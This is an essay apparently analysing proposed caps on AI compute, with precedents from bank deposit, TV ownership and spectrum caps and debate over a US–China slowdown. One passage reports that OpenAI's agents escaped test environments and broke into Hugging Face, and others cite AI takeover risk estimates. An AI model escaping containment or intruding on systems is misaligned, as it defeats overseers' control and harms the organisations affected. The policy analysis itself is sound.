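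A global share cap would affect companies and countries very differently. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute, while OpenAI used less than 2 million. A 20 percent cap would therefore restrict Google if it applied to ownership, but probably nobody if it applied to use. Among countries, a 50 percent cap would restrict only the United States. The world total is an outside estimate, so a company near the limit could not be sure whether it was complying.

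### Would a safety cap spread power anyway?

A cap that slows everyone down can reduce the value of a lead. Suppose one company is six months ahead of its nearest rival, and AI systems speed up its research tenfold. In the six months the rival needs to reach the company's current position, the company could make five years of progress at the ordinary pace. If a cap kept research at that ordinary pace, the company would make only six months of progress. The argument is strongest if AI does speed up AI research, and it applies even to a cap whose only stated purpose is safety.

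Alongside the slowdown, Plan A's scenario makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders can "check the AI company's homework". Openness probably does more than the quotas to spread power among companies, because rivals can copy published methods, whereas a quota only limits how many chips a country has.

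Aguirre has a more radical reason for thinking that a safety cap is enough. According to the subtitle of a later essay, *Control Inversion*, superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it". If so, nobody could control a superintelligence well enough to dominate others with it, and preventing superintelligence would deal with both dangers. But a company or government could gain a great deal of power from weaker systems that do obey it. A cap on training runs would leave those systems legal and would not limit how many copies of them it could run.

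### How a safety cap could concentrate power

Caps on new training would protect companies that already have large models. The two detailed drafts from late 2025 would let companies keep running existing models that far exceed the new limit, while barring newcomers from training equivalents. Open-weight models would reduce this advantage, but the drafts' limit on post-training would keep newcomers from improving them much.

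Compliance costs also take up a larger share of a small firm's budget. If each monthly audit cost $400,000, about what METR spent on AI services in its recent investigation, a company would pay $4.8 million a year. A start-up that rented 500 H100s at an illustrative $2 an hour each would spend $8.8 million a year on computing, so the audits would raise that bill by more than half. At the same rent, they would add less than 0.02 percent to the cost of the chips that OpenAI uses. Exempting small companies solves most of this problem, and the California bill would do this by covering only five labs. But a firm would then start paying compliance costs just as it grew large enough to challenge those labs.

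A cap on chip production could concentrate power further. *Computational Power and AI*, an AI Now Institute report by Vipra and Myers West, argues that scarcity already gives market power to the few companies that control chips and cloud computing. During the 2023 shortage, Nvidia gave smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave better access to H100 chips than the largest ones. This helped the smaller companies compete, but it also showed how much influence a supplier has over who gets chips when they are scarce. Under a production cap, the shortage would be permanent unless governments controlled who got the chips.

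If governments controlled computing power, they would gain concentrated power themselves. Under the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the United States and China would tell chip companies to supply only licensed customers, and would send inspectors to check. Whoever issues the licences can decide which companies survive. The plan also includes "mutually assured compute destruction", which would let each government threaten the data centres that the other's economy depended on. A government might accept the plan as written and later use the same licences and inspectors against its domestic opponents.

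The form of the rule affects how easily officials could abuse it. The AI Futures Project argues that a company could still bribe a government to overlook forbidden computing, but that such corruption would be easier to catch than a biased judgement about risk. A FLOP count is either right or wrong, so nobody can defend a false one as a matter of opinion. This is a good reason to prefer numerical rules, but they offer little protection if the same government appoints the auditors.

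Capped firms can also act together. Under the absolute cap in the example, B and C would together hold 45 of the 70 units, or 64 percent, a larger share than A held before the cap. A merger would break the cap, but an informal agreement to share research or divide customers might not. A government could direct all the firms in its territory, so limits on each company would do little to stop a state from dominating.

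Safety policy sometimes encourages rival companies to cooperate. Under the AI Futures Project's option of limiting each company's estimated risk, companies would have a reason to agree to use AI methods that are safer but ten times less efficient. Competition authorities normally treat an agreement among rivals to offer a worse product as a cartel. A safety law would probably need to exempt such agreements, and the exemption would have to be narrow enough that companies could not use it to fix prices or keep out newcomers.

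### Remedies from competition policy

Competition scholars have mostly sought to limit what large owners of compute can do with it, rather than how much they own. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025), published by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, is the most detailed plan. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold about two thirds of the cloud market and operate roughly six in ten of the world's AI data centres. They also invest in and compete with AI developers that rent from them.

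Ramzanali's first remedy is structural separation, a ban on owning two lines of business that create a conflict of interest. A cloud company could not also own AI models, or applications that depend on the cloud. Amazon would have to part with its cloud business, and the two companies could not share staff or directors. Precedents include a 1906 law that kept American railroads out of coal mining. Researchers at the AI Now Institute and the Open Markets Institute, among others, have discussed or called for separation in cloud computing.

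If Firm A in the example were a cloud company with its own AI lab, separating the two would leave the cloud company with 50 units and the lab with none. Ownership of computing power would be as concentrated as before, but the cloud company would no longer have a reason to favour that lab over its competitors.

The second remedy is a duty to serve, which Ramzanali calls neutrality. Cloud companies would have to accept customers with lawful and reasonable uses and treat similar customers alike. They could not reserve scarce chips for favoured customers or attract developers with free credits. They would also have to disclose how they set prices and ration capacity. Related rules would let customers move their data to another provider for free. The duty covers only lawful uses, so a cloud company could still refuse to host a training run above a legal cap.

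Neither remedy covers companies that use only their own data centres. Ramzanali exempts these "private clouds" partly to keep the law manageable, and acknowledges that a developer such as Meta could therefore still own both its models and the chips they run on. A cloud company might also stop renting out chips and keep them for its own models in order to qualify for the exemption. That would leave less compute for everyone else, contrary to the law's purpose.

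Merger control deals with concentration more directly, but only when one company buys another. Vipra and Myers West describe how the US Federal Trade Commission opposed Nvidia's attempt to buy the chip designer Arm, which would have been the chip industry's largest merger. The commission feared that Nvidia would restrict its rivals' access to Arm's technology, and the companies called off the deal in 2022. In the example, merger control could stop A from buying C and reaching 70 units, but not from ordering another 20 units from a chip maker.

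None of Ramzanali's six recommendations sets a numerical limit on compute. Four of them cover moving data between providers, protecting the cloud as critical infrastructure, restricting foreign ownership and checking customers' identities. All six are private proposals for federal legislation. Congress failed to pass a broader separation bill, the Ending Platform Monopolies Act of 2021.

Competition scholars may avoid numerical caps because they want more compute to reach more people. The absolute cap in the example removes 30 of the 100 units from use. A competition authority would normally count that as a loss to customers, while someone who fears superintelligence might count it as the main benefit.

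None of the treaty drafts, advocacy plans, bills or competition proposals described so far would cap one company's share of the world's compute. The Pause Button paper comes close by suggesting ceilings on how many chips one buyer may purchase, as does the California bill, which would limit how a company divides its own compute, however much it has. Anyone drafting a global share cap would have to choose a percentage, reliably measure the world total, and decide what happens when a company's share rises because a rival goes out of business.

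## What do ownership caps in banking, broadcasting and spectrum show?

American law has capped a single company's share of bank deposits, the television audience and the radio frequencies that mobile phones use. These caps were mainly meant to stop any one company from becoming too large, so they are a better precedent for AI caps that aim to limit concentrated power than for those that aim to limit dangerous systems.

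| Cap | Limit | What it restricts | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank deposits | 10% of US deposits | Interstate bank mergers | In force since the 1990s |
| Financial liabilities | 10% of all financial companies' liabilities | Mergers and takeovers | In force under a 2010 law |
| Television audience | 39% of US households | New and transferred station licences | Repealed in August; lawsuits pending |
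| Mobile spectrum | 45 MHz in one area, later 55 MHz | Purchases from rivals and at auction | Ended in 2003 |

### Banking: a cap on mergers

For much of the twentieth century, American banks could not expand freely across state lines. In 1994 Congress removed most of the barriers with the *Riegle-Neal Interstate Banking and Branching Efficiency Act*, but added a cap to keep a few banks from dominating the national market. Regulators may not approve an interstate merger if the resulting bank and its affiliates would control more than 10 percent of the nation's insured deposits, according to the text in *Market Share Cap*, from the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, which campaigns against corporate concentration. No bank was close to 10 percent at the time, so the cap forced none to shrink.

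The law allows a bank to pass 10 percent of deposits by opening branches and attracting customers, as JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America have both done, but the bank then cannot merge with a healthy bank in another state. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2014) describes the law too broadly, as a ban on holding more than 10 percent of deposits.

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress added a second cap, based on liabilities, in section 622 of the Dodd-Frank Act. Deposits are only part of what a large financial company owes, and some of the firms that nearly brought down the system had few of them. *Title 12 Banks and Banking* bars a financial company from taking over another if its liabilities would then exceed 10 percent of the total for all financial companies. The Federal Reserve calculates that total, which was about $21.63 trillion in 2015 according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed Calculates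 Liability Concentration Limit* (2015), so the limit was about $2.16 trillion.

For most American banks, "liabilities" here means assets weighted by risk, minus regulatory capital. US government bonds have a weight of zero, while an ordinary business loan usually counts in full. Two banks that owe the same amount can therefore be at very different distances from the cap. For a foreign company, only its American operations count.

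The Federal Reserve also had to decide which deals count as takeovers. The final rule also bars a company at the limit from gaining control of another through merchant banking, in which banks buy ordinary businesses as investments (Federal Reserve Board, 2014). Staying below 10 percent doesn't guarantee approval, because the Federal Reserve may also weigh a merger's risk to financial stability.

A company may exceed the liabilities cap only with the Federal Reserve's written consent, and only to take over a failing bank, complete a deal that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) is assisting, or make a purchase that barely increases its liabilities. The deposit cap has a similar exception for failing banks.

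That exception mattered in May 2023, when regulators closed First Republic Bank and the FDIC sold it to JPMorgan. JPMorgan already held more than 10 percent of the country's deposits, and the purchase added about $92 billion. The FDIC must normally accept the offer that costs its insurance fund least, and a very large bank can often afford to make it. Depositors had access to their money the same day, but the country's largest bank grew through a purchase the cap would normally have blocked.

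The 1994 law also capped a bank's share of deposits within each state at 30 percent and let states change or abolish that limit. Only Michigan and Utah abolished it in the first few years. Over a later ten-year period, more than 15 states did so, according to ILSR, often at the request of banking lobbyists and with little public discussion.

Regulators can also limit a bank's growth when no merger is involved. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from exceeding its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, after a scandal over fake customer accounts. It allowed an exception for emergency small-business loans in 2020 and lifted the cap in June 2025. But the cap was a penalty for one company's misconduct, and Congress has never imposed such a limit on banks in general.

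### Television: how Congress arrived at 39 percent

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, first limited television ownership in 1941. It initially limited the number of stations a company could own, and later also limited the company's "reach", the percentage of American households in markets where it has a station. The history below comes from the July draft of the FCC's repeal order, *Amendment of Section 73.3555(e) of the Commission's Rules* (2026).

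| Year | Limit for one owner | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 3 stations | FCC |
| 1944 | 5 stations | FCC |
| 1954 | 7 stations | FCC |
| 1984 | 12 stations, ending after six years | FCC |
| 1985 | 12 stations and 25% of households, with no end date | FCC |
| 1996 | 35% of households | Congress |
| 2003 | 45% of households | FCC |
| 2004 | 39% of households | Congress |
| 2026 | None | FCC |

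The 2003 increase angered members of both parties in Congress, and House and Senate negotiators agreed to restore the 35 percent limit. After President Bush threatened a veto, Senator Ted Stevens settled on 39 percent with the White House, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Deal on TV Cap Fractures Coalition*. CBS's parent company already owned stations reaching 39 percent of viewers, and Fox's parent company owned stations reaching 38 percent, so neither had to sell any.

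PBS (2003) called those two companies the deal's "apparent losers" because they had no room to expand, while NBC and ABC could still buy stations. But they would have lost more under a 35 percent cap. Stevens said 39 percent was "a lot better than 45%," but the reports of the bargaining mention no evidence that it was better for viewers than 37 or 41 percent.

The 2004 law gave owners who exceeded the limit two years to sell enough stations to comply, and barred the FCC from exempting them, according to the Congressional Research Service (2004). Gomez (2026), in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, adds that an owner could keep its stations if it exceeded the limit only because the population had grown.

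### How a 39 percent cap allowed 62 percent

In 1985, analogue television signals in the ultra-high frequency (UHF) band were weaker than those in the older VHF band, so the FCC counted only half the households in a UHF station's market toward its ownership cap. This "UHF discount" stopped making sense in 2009, when stations finished switching to digital broadcasting and UHF became the better band. By the end of that year, 73 percent of commercial stations used UHF, up from 41 percent in 1985.

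The FCC abolished the UHF discount in 2016 and restored it in 2017 under a new chairman. With the discount, a company that owned only UHF stations could reach 78 percent of households under a 39 percent cap. Scherer (2021), in *Federal Communications Commission (FCC) Media Ownership Rules*, calculated that Nexstar, the largest owner, reached 62 percent of households but counted as reaching only 38.2 percent.

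Nexstar could also influence stations it didn't own. In 2020 it agreed to finance and help run a New York station that belonged to another company. The deal extended its reach to 44 percent, even with the discount. The FCC had attribution rules for local markets, but it never wrote general rules on how to treat such partnerships under the national cap. Scherer notes that the FCC sometimes decided case by case and sometimes allowed an arrangement by staying silent.

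### A waiver, then repeal

In March 2026 the FCC's Media Bureau approved Nexstar's purchase of Tegna, a rival with 64 full-power stations, and waived the cap for it. Nexstar put the combined reach at 54.5 percent, according to TV Tech's *FCC Sets Comment Deadlines for Nexstar-Tegna Merger*. The campaign group Free Press put it at 80 percent without the UHF discount in *Trump FCC's Ignores Evidence and the Law, Approves Nexstar's Tegna Takeover* (2026). In its approval order, the FCC stressed that Nexstar would own less than 15 percent of television stations.

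On 6 August the FCC voted 2–1 to repeal the cap and judge each merger individually. In its draft order, it argues that television networks depend less on local stations than they once did, because they can stream programmes directly to viewers, and that reach is a poor measure of power. The broadcasters' trade association told the FCC that in 2024 fewer than 10% of Americans were watching broadcast stations at any given minute, even in prime time.

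The objection to measuring reach is reasonable, since a station can reach a household that never watches it. But the same objection would also support a cap on actual viewing. In 2003 the FCC kept a cap mainly to protect local stations' power to bargain with the national networks. It now thinks larger station groups would bargain better. Gomez, who dissented, replied that these groups are also national companies and increasingly decide what their local stations broadcast.

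The FCC's authority to abolish the cap depends on how Congress wrote the 2004 law. Congress directed the FCC to "modify its rules" to set the limit at 39 percent, and the FCC argues that the power to modify a rule includes the power to change it again. In 2002 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress could have protected the earlier limit by writing it into the statute.

Gomez argues that Congress put the 39 percent ownership cap into statute in 2004. The law refers directly to a 39 percent limitation when it requires owners to sell stations, and it forbids the FCC to forbear from applying that limitation. Forbearance applies only to statutes, so the ban would have been pointless if the cap were an ordinary FCC rule. This is a strong argument, though Congress could have made it unnecessary by drafting the law more clearly.

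The courts have not yet settled the dispute over the FCC's repeal of its national TV ownership cap. In November, a coalition of unions and nonprofits asked the Ninth Circuit appeals court to suspend the repeal while it considers their challenge, according to the NewsGuild (2026), a journalists' union in the coalition. Cable and satellite industry groups filed similar challenges in the D.C. Circuit, Jacobson reported in *As Expected, FCC Sued Over National TV Owner Cap Deletion* (2026).

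Antitrust law has done more than the cap to hold back the Nexstar-Tegna merger. Thirteen states and the satellite company DirecTV are suing, and a court has issued a preliminary injunction. On the day the FCC repealed the cap, a judge ruled that Nexstar had violated the injunction by making board appointments (Bastidas, *Judge Says Nexstar Violated Tegna Merger Preliminary Injunction With Board Appointments*, 2026). The trial is due in July 2027 (Law360, *Nexstar-Tegna Merger Challenge Gets July 2027 Trial Date*).

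### Mobile spectrum: from a cap to a screen

Mobile operators need licences to use radio frequencies, which regulators measure in megahertz (MHz). In 1994, before auctioning a large new set of licences, the FCC ruled that no operator could hold more than 45 MHz in one area. About 180 MHz was available for mobile service, so the cap left room for at least four operators in every area.

The FCC generally treated an investor with a stake of 20 percent or more in another operator as if it held all of that operator's spectrum. It did the same for a company whose management contract gave it control over another's prices or services. Because the cap covered auctions as well as mergers, an operator could not avoid it by growing internally, as a bank could. But the operator could still carry more traffic on the same frequencies by building more masts or installing better equipment.

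The FCC raised its spectrum cap to 55 MHz in rural areas in 1999 and everywhere in 2001, when it also decided to end the cap on 1 January 2003. It replaced the cap with a "screen", a level of spectrum holdings above which it examines a deal more closely. When the operator Cingular bought AT&T Wireless in 2004, the screen was 70 MHz, about a third of the spectrum then suitable for mobile service. The FCC has raised the screen as more spectrum has become available.

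The FCC's spectrum screen is more like a reporting threshold than a hard cap, because exceeding it only leads to further review. In 2019 the FCC approved T-Mobile's purchase of Sprint even though the combined company exceeded the screen in many areas.

Britain's regulator, Ofcom, has used hard caps in individual auctions. Before its 2018 auction, it capped each operator at 340 MHz, about 37 percent of the mobile spectrum it expected to be usable by 2020. A second cap of 255 MHz covered spectrum that operators could use immediately. BT, which owned the operator EE, already held that much, so it kept its spectrum but could not bid for one of the two bands on sale. O2 won all 40 MHz available in that band.

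### Effects on prices and concentration

The number of national mobile operators in the United States fell from six in 2003 to three in 2020. The 55 MHz spectrum cap would have hindered some of the mergers, since large operators could hardly have combined under it, but regulators could also have blocked those mergers without a cap. Consumer prices for mobile service kept falling after 2003. This is only weak evidence that the cap was unnecessary, because better equipment was reducing the cost of carrying each unit of data anyway.

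The political scientists Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain found in 2019 that television stations bought by the conglomerate Sinclair covered more national politics and less local politics than other stations in the same markets, and moved to the right. This supports the fear that national owners change local news. But the study covers only one buyer, so it doesn't show what an average merger does, let alone whether the limit should be 35 or 45 percent.

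Supporters of the television cap also predict that larger station groups would charge cable companies more to carry their channels, and that viewers would eventually pay for the increase. The FCC thinks larger groups would attract more investment and produce more local programming. Both predictions could be right, because a company with more bargaining power can raise its fees and spend some of the money on news.

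### A merger cap would miss most growth in computing power

The cap on bank deposits limits growth through mergers. A similar cap on computing power would not have restricted OpenAI's seventeenfold growth in two years, because OpenAI rented most of the computing power it added.

Banking can leave internal growth alone partly because market shares change slowly. If a bank with 5 percent of deposits grows 5 percent a year faster than the total, it needs about 14 years to reach 10 percent. If an AI developer with 5 percent of the world's compute grows fourfold a year while the total grows 2.5-fold, it needs:

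ln 2 / ln (4 / 2.5) = about 1.5 years

A share cap on compute would therefore have to cover purchases, construction and rental as well as mergers. The spectrum cap is the better model because it covered every way of getting a licence. But operators need the government's permission to use a frequency, while most companies can buy chips without it. A compute cap would need a permit for large purchases or regular reports like those that let the Federal Reserve check Wells Fargo's size.

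A cap on chip holdings would still let developers get more from the same chips, as mobile operators did with the same spectrum. This matters little for a competition rule, at least if rivals can adopt similar improvements.

### Measuring a total that grows quickly

Under section 622, the Federal Reserve compares a company's liabilities with an industry total from the end of the previous year, which is nearly a year old by December. Banking changes slowly enough for this to work, but if the world's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a company with 5 percent of current compute would appear to have about 12 percent when measured against a year-old total. A compute regulator would have to update the total at least every quarter, and would need figures from foreign owners, whom it could not force to report.

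The UHF discount shows how a conversion rate in the formula could outlast the reason for it. Suppose a law counted chips with slow network connections at half their processing speed because they are poor at training large models. If developers learned to train over slow connections, the discount would no longer be justified, but by then companies would have filled their data centres with these chips and would lobby to keep it. A law could reduce this risk by making any discount expire unless a technical body renewed it.

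In Section 622, Congress fixed the percentage, and the Federal Reserve updates the total each year. The same division would be useful for compute because the permitted amount could grow with the industry, without giving an agency the power to abolish the cap in a 2–1 vote. It suits a share cap better than a FLOP limit on training runs, which someone would have to keep lowering.

### Existing holders, failed companies and political pressure

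Companies already above a cap are easier to deal with in compute than in television, where the number of households barely grows and an owner above the limit has to sell stations. Suppose one company owns half of all AI chips when a 40 percent cap takes effect, and everyone else's holdings grow 2.5-fold a year. If the company stopped adding chips, its share would fall to 40 percent in about five months. A law could therefore let the company keep its chips and only bar it from adding more, much as Ofcom did with BT.

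This works only for a share cap. If the cap were a fixed number of chips, a company above it would stay above it until it sold some of its chips or they wore out.

The bargain over 39 percent suggests that legislators might set the cap at whatever share the largest company already has. Google owns roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute, so a 25 percent cap would be the obvious compromise. It would stop Google from increasing its share but let other companies grow as large. That could still be worthwhile, though it would make little immediate difference to anyone else.

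A compute law might also need a rule for failing companies, but it could be stricter than banking's. A failed bank's customers may need their money within days, but most chips can sit idle for a few weeks while a court finds a buyer below the cap. Hospitals or government agencies that rely on a failed company's AI models would need uninterrupted service, so a regulator could let a larger company run those services temporarily and require it to give up the extra chips by a fixed date.

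### Rented chips and foreign data centres

Nexstar's New York partnership resembles a deal in which a cloud company runs a developer's models on chips that don't count towards the developer's total. The FCC counts spectrum under a long-term lease towards the holdings of both the licence holder and the company renting it. A compute law could likewise count capacity under a long rental contract towards both companies' totals, so that neither could escape the cap by transferring capacity to the other on paper.

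Computing power rented by the hour is harder to cap, because a company's holdings can change several times within one reporting period. If a law limited a developer to an average of 150,000 H100-equivalents each quarter, the developer could rent 400,000 for 30 days and none for the rest of the quarter, and average about 133,000. At 40 percent of peak speed, 30 days would be enough for a training run of about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, close to Grok 4's.

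A cap on average computing power is adequate if the concern is lasting market power, because a company that has computing power for only one month in three can't dominate a market with it. It is a poor safeguard against a dangerous training run, so a law meant to prevent one would also need to limit peak use or the size of the run.

The older caps also depend on geography in a way that a cap on computing could not. A television broadcaster cannot serve households in Atlanta with frequencies licensed in Malaysia, but an AI developer can serve them from a data centre in Malaysia with only a short delay, or train a model there and use it in the United States. An American cap would therefore have to cover American companies' computing abroad. It would constrain foreign competitors much less, especially those that neither operate in the United States nor need its chips.

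## Can a country or company adopt a cap before its rivals do?

A cap that binds only American companies would leave foreign competitors free to catch up, and a cap that one company adopts by itself would also leave its rivals at home free to catch up. Many people who want to slow AI down therefore want everyone to slow down together, but others think the United States, or even a single company, should go first.

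### The case for waiting

The July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier* was signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally, and that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools.

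The letter is good evidence that people inside the companies feel this pressure. It doesn't show that a one-sided slowdown would fail, and its signatories didn't propose a cap. One of them, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, added that labs should start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

Whether adopting a cap first could work depends on what the rivals want. Suppose two developers can each race or accept a cap. If each would rather race whatever the other does, both will race, even if both would prefer that both were capped. Only an enforceable agreement helps in that case. But if each would accept a cap once it was sure the other would too, a convincing first step by one of them might be enough. The second case requires leaders who fear losing control of AI more than they want to win.

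*Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) argues against companies stopping alone with no plan for what happens if the race continues (SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"). Alexander would prefer a global pause. If that fails, Alexander wants the leading companies that take alignment seriously to pause together for as long as their joint lead lasts. Two companies that are two months ahead of everyone else, for example, could pause for two months. Alexander thinks they should pause as late as possible, because AI systems on the brink of superintelligence would be the most useful for alignment research, which tries to make AI do what people intend. On this view, a company that adopts a strict cap today uses up its lead too early.

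### The case for going first

The AI Futures Project makes the case for American caps without a Chinese commitment. Chinese companies use distillation to learn from American models, and they use algorithms that Americans discovered. If American models improved more slowly, Chinese companies would have less to copy or steal. The group puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped.

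tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, also focus on how the gap would change if the United States slowed down. They separate what China can do with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments and espionage. They single out distillation because it may matter a lot and looks relatively fixable. If they are right, an American cap would work better alongside measures against distillation, since the existing American models would still be there to copy.

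Security is another reason to adopt a cap before rivals do. According to the AI Futures Project, American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined state, so China might obtain a superhuman system soon after an American company built one. A slower pace would give companies time to improve their security, and the United States might even have a larger lead by the time such systems existed.

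A domestic cap would also give auditors practice and set a precedent that a later agreement could build on. China might follow because it too wants AI to be safe. If China didn't follow, the United States could speed up again before China overtook it.

The group expects a domestic slowdown to gain a year or so at most, and an international agreement to gain years or perhaps decades. In one illustration, assessors put the chance of an AI takeover at 75 percent if AI development continues at full speed, and around 40 percent under a slowdown that still keeps the United States ahead of China. These figures are only examples, but they show how much danger the group thinks could remain after a one-sided slowdown.

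In the November essay, Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require a deal with China. Lifland still thinks the United States should pause first, to gain time and show China that it is serious. In this plan, it would resume only if negotiations failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

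### Can the United States afford to slow down?

Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the US can. In the article, from the research organisation Forethought, Parrack accepts the safety case for slowing and examines how much slowing would weaken national security. Parrack assumes that companies would limit the compute they use for research but continue to deploy their models, and that AI systems will do more and more of the research, so a country with more chips will have more researchers.

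Parrack thinks the main American advantage over China is having about nine times as much compute, which China would need years to match. The few months by which American models are ahead matter less in this view, because even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces.

The advantage in research is smaller, because doubling a lab's chips less than doubles the speed of its research. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. On these figures, research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. An American lab could therefore give up a lot of research compute and still do research as fast as its Chinese counterpart.

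How much research compute the United States could give up depends on whether its lead over China is measured between the countries or between their leading labs. Suppose developers in both countries use 64 percent of their compute for capabilities research, and only the Americans cut that share to 15 percent, as the AI Futures Project's researchers have proposed. The United States as a whole would still have about 2.1 times China's research compute, but the leading American lab would have only about 0.8 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. To keep twice its counterpart's research compute, that lab would have to use at least about 37 percent of its compute for capabilities research.

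Parrack also calculates that if China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left for deployment. If the United States holds 9 units of compute and China holds 1, that leaves 8.5 against 0.5. This assumes that the American labs match China's research compute collectively. If five American labs each matched it, the ratio would be 13. Each lab would also need as much compute as half of China's total, which at the end of 2025 was about 1 million H100-equivalents, more than half of what OpenAI was using.

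Parrack suggests that slowing down might delay progress very little, because haste causes setbacks. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. Its AI agents had escaped their test environments and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of suspicious activity by its agents. This is a good argument for more careful testing, but it doesn't show that a 15 percent cap would cause little delay. The cap's proponents expect it to delay an intelligence explosion by about a year.

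The nine-to-one ratio is uncertain. Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published by the Hoover Institution in November, puts it at roughly seven to one, close to the ratio between the 72 and 10 percent shares that Epoch AI reports. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, starts from ten to one and finds that most current safety demands would reduce the US advantage by only 1 or 2 percent. That finding doesn't extend to a hard cap, and the essay notes that most people who discuss a full pause want a mutual one.

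The first of three objections Parrack considers is that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. China's 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, combined in one project, would have exceeded OpenAI's 1.7 million. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the central issue is whether one Chinese lab can get enough chips to match the American frontier. China could already match training clusters of about 100,000 chips and might keep up at 300,000 to 500,000, but CSIS expects a single frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030 if trends continue. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) adds that China's smaller total limits how many companies it can keep at the frontier and how widely it can deploy their models. Pooling would make both problems worse, so this objection weakens Parrack's argument about deployment less than the one about research.

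Another objection is that export controls might fail while the United States was holding back. Selling China 500,000 H200s, which the January 2026 rule could permit, would have reduced the American advantage at the end of 2025 from nine to one to about seven to one. Controls also affect only part of China's progress. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that controls alone will largely fail to slow China, and not only because of smuggling. An American cap that relied on a fixed ratio would therefore need regular review.

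The United States might also lose its lead by misjudging how close China was. Parrack's proposal leaves some room for error, because the United States could use, say, twice as much compute for research as China, so that its lead kept growing, and use the rest for safety, security and deployment. It would still need good intelligence about how much compute China was using for research.

### Equal caps on unequal holdings

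If both countries accept the same ceiling, they don't give up the same amount. Suppose the United States has 9 units of compute and China has 1.

| Rule | United States | China | Ratio | Units given up (US, China) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 9 | 1 | 9 to 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ceiling of 3 each | 3 | 1 | 3 to 1 | 6, 0 |
| Ceiling of 1 each | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 | 8, 0 |
| Both halve their holdings | 4.5 | 0.5 | 9 to 1 | 4.5, 0.5 |

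A ceiling of 3 units would not constrain China at first. If its compute grew 2.5-fold a year, China would reach the ceiling and match the United States in about 1.2 years. Until then, a ceiling adopted only by the United States would have the same effect as one accepted by both countries. The United States could therefore adopt the ceiling alone and use that time to negotiate China's acceptance. If the United States instead froze its holdings at 9 units, China would need about 2.4 years to catch up.

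Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Halving both countries' computing power would be an equal cut in percentage terms but would preserve China's disadvantage, as would an equal limit on the share of compute used for research. Under an equal limit on each training run, the United States could still carry out nine times as many runs as China.

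In the Plan A scenario, the United States has 35 percent of the world's compute by 2040, China 20 percent and other countries 45 percent, according to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Before the deal, the American and Chinese shares were 80 and 8 percent. Forethought worries that if the deal collapsed, China would be in a much stronger position to win the race than it is today. The narrower gap in compute would make the plan attractive to China, but it is also what American officials would find hardest to accept.

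### How the naval treaty divided fleets

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of both individual ships and whole fleets. No new battleship could displace more than 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. In return for Japan accepting three fifths of the American total, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands.

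The limit on each battleship resembles a cap on a single training run or facility, and the limit on a country's total tonnage resembles a cap on all the compute of one company or country. Cruisers had only the first kind of limit. Each could displace up to 10,000 tons and carry 8-inch guns, but a country could build as many as it liked. The main navies soon built large numbers of cruisers at or near the limit, and in 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan had to agree on totals for cruisers as well. A cap on individual training runs could likewise lead developers to do many runs just below it.

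States also moved into weapons that the negotiators had treated as less important. The United States and Japan turned unfinished battleships and battlecruisers into aircraft carriers, which the treaty allowed, and carriers later proved more valuable than battleships. Japan and Italy cheated by building cruisers well over the 10,000-ton limit and reporting lower figures, which was easier because the treaty provided for no inspectors.

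Japan came to resent the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which allowed it fewer battleships than Britain or the United States. It gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended two years later. The treaty still held back battleship building for over a decade, and breaking out of it was slow because a battleship took years to build. The fastest-built data centre so far took about four months, so countries would have much less warning if a rival broke out of a compute treaty.

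### Caps with conditions attached

A government could pass a cap that takes effect only when a rival adopts a similar one. This would not put the country at a disadvantage if the rival refused, but it would lose the benefits of going first, because the country's companies would keep producing advances for others to copy. Each government might also wait for the other to act first.

If a cap takes effect only once a rival joins, someone has to decide whether the rival has really joined. Irving (2026) argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that a company's promise to pause if others do can be harder to obtain than an outright pause, because the company has to act on ambiguous evidence about what its competitors are doing.

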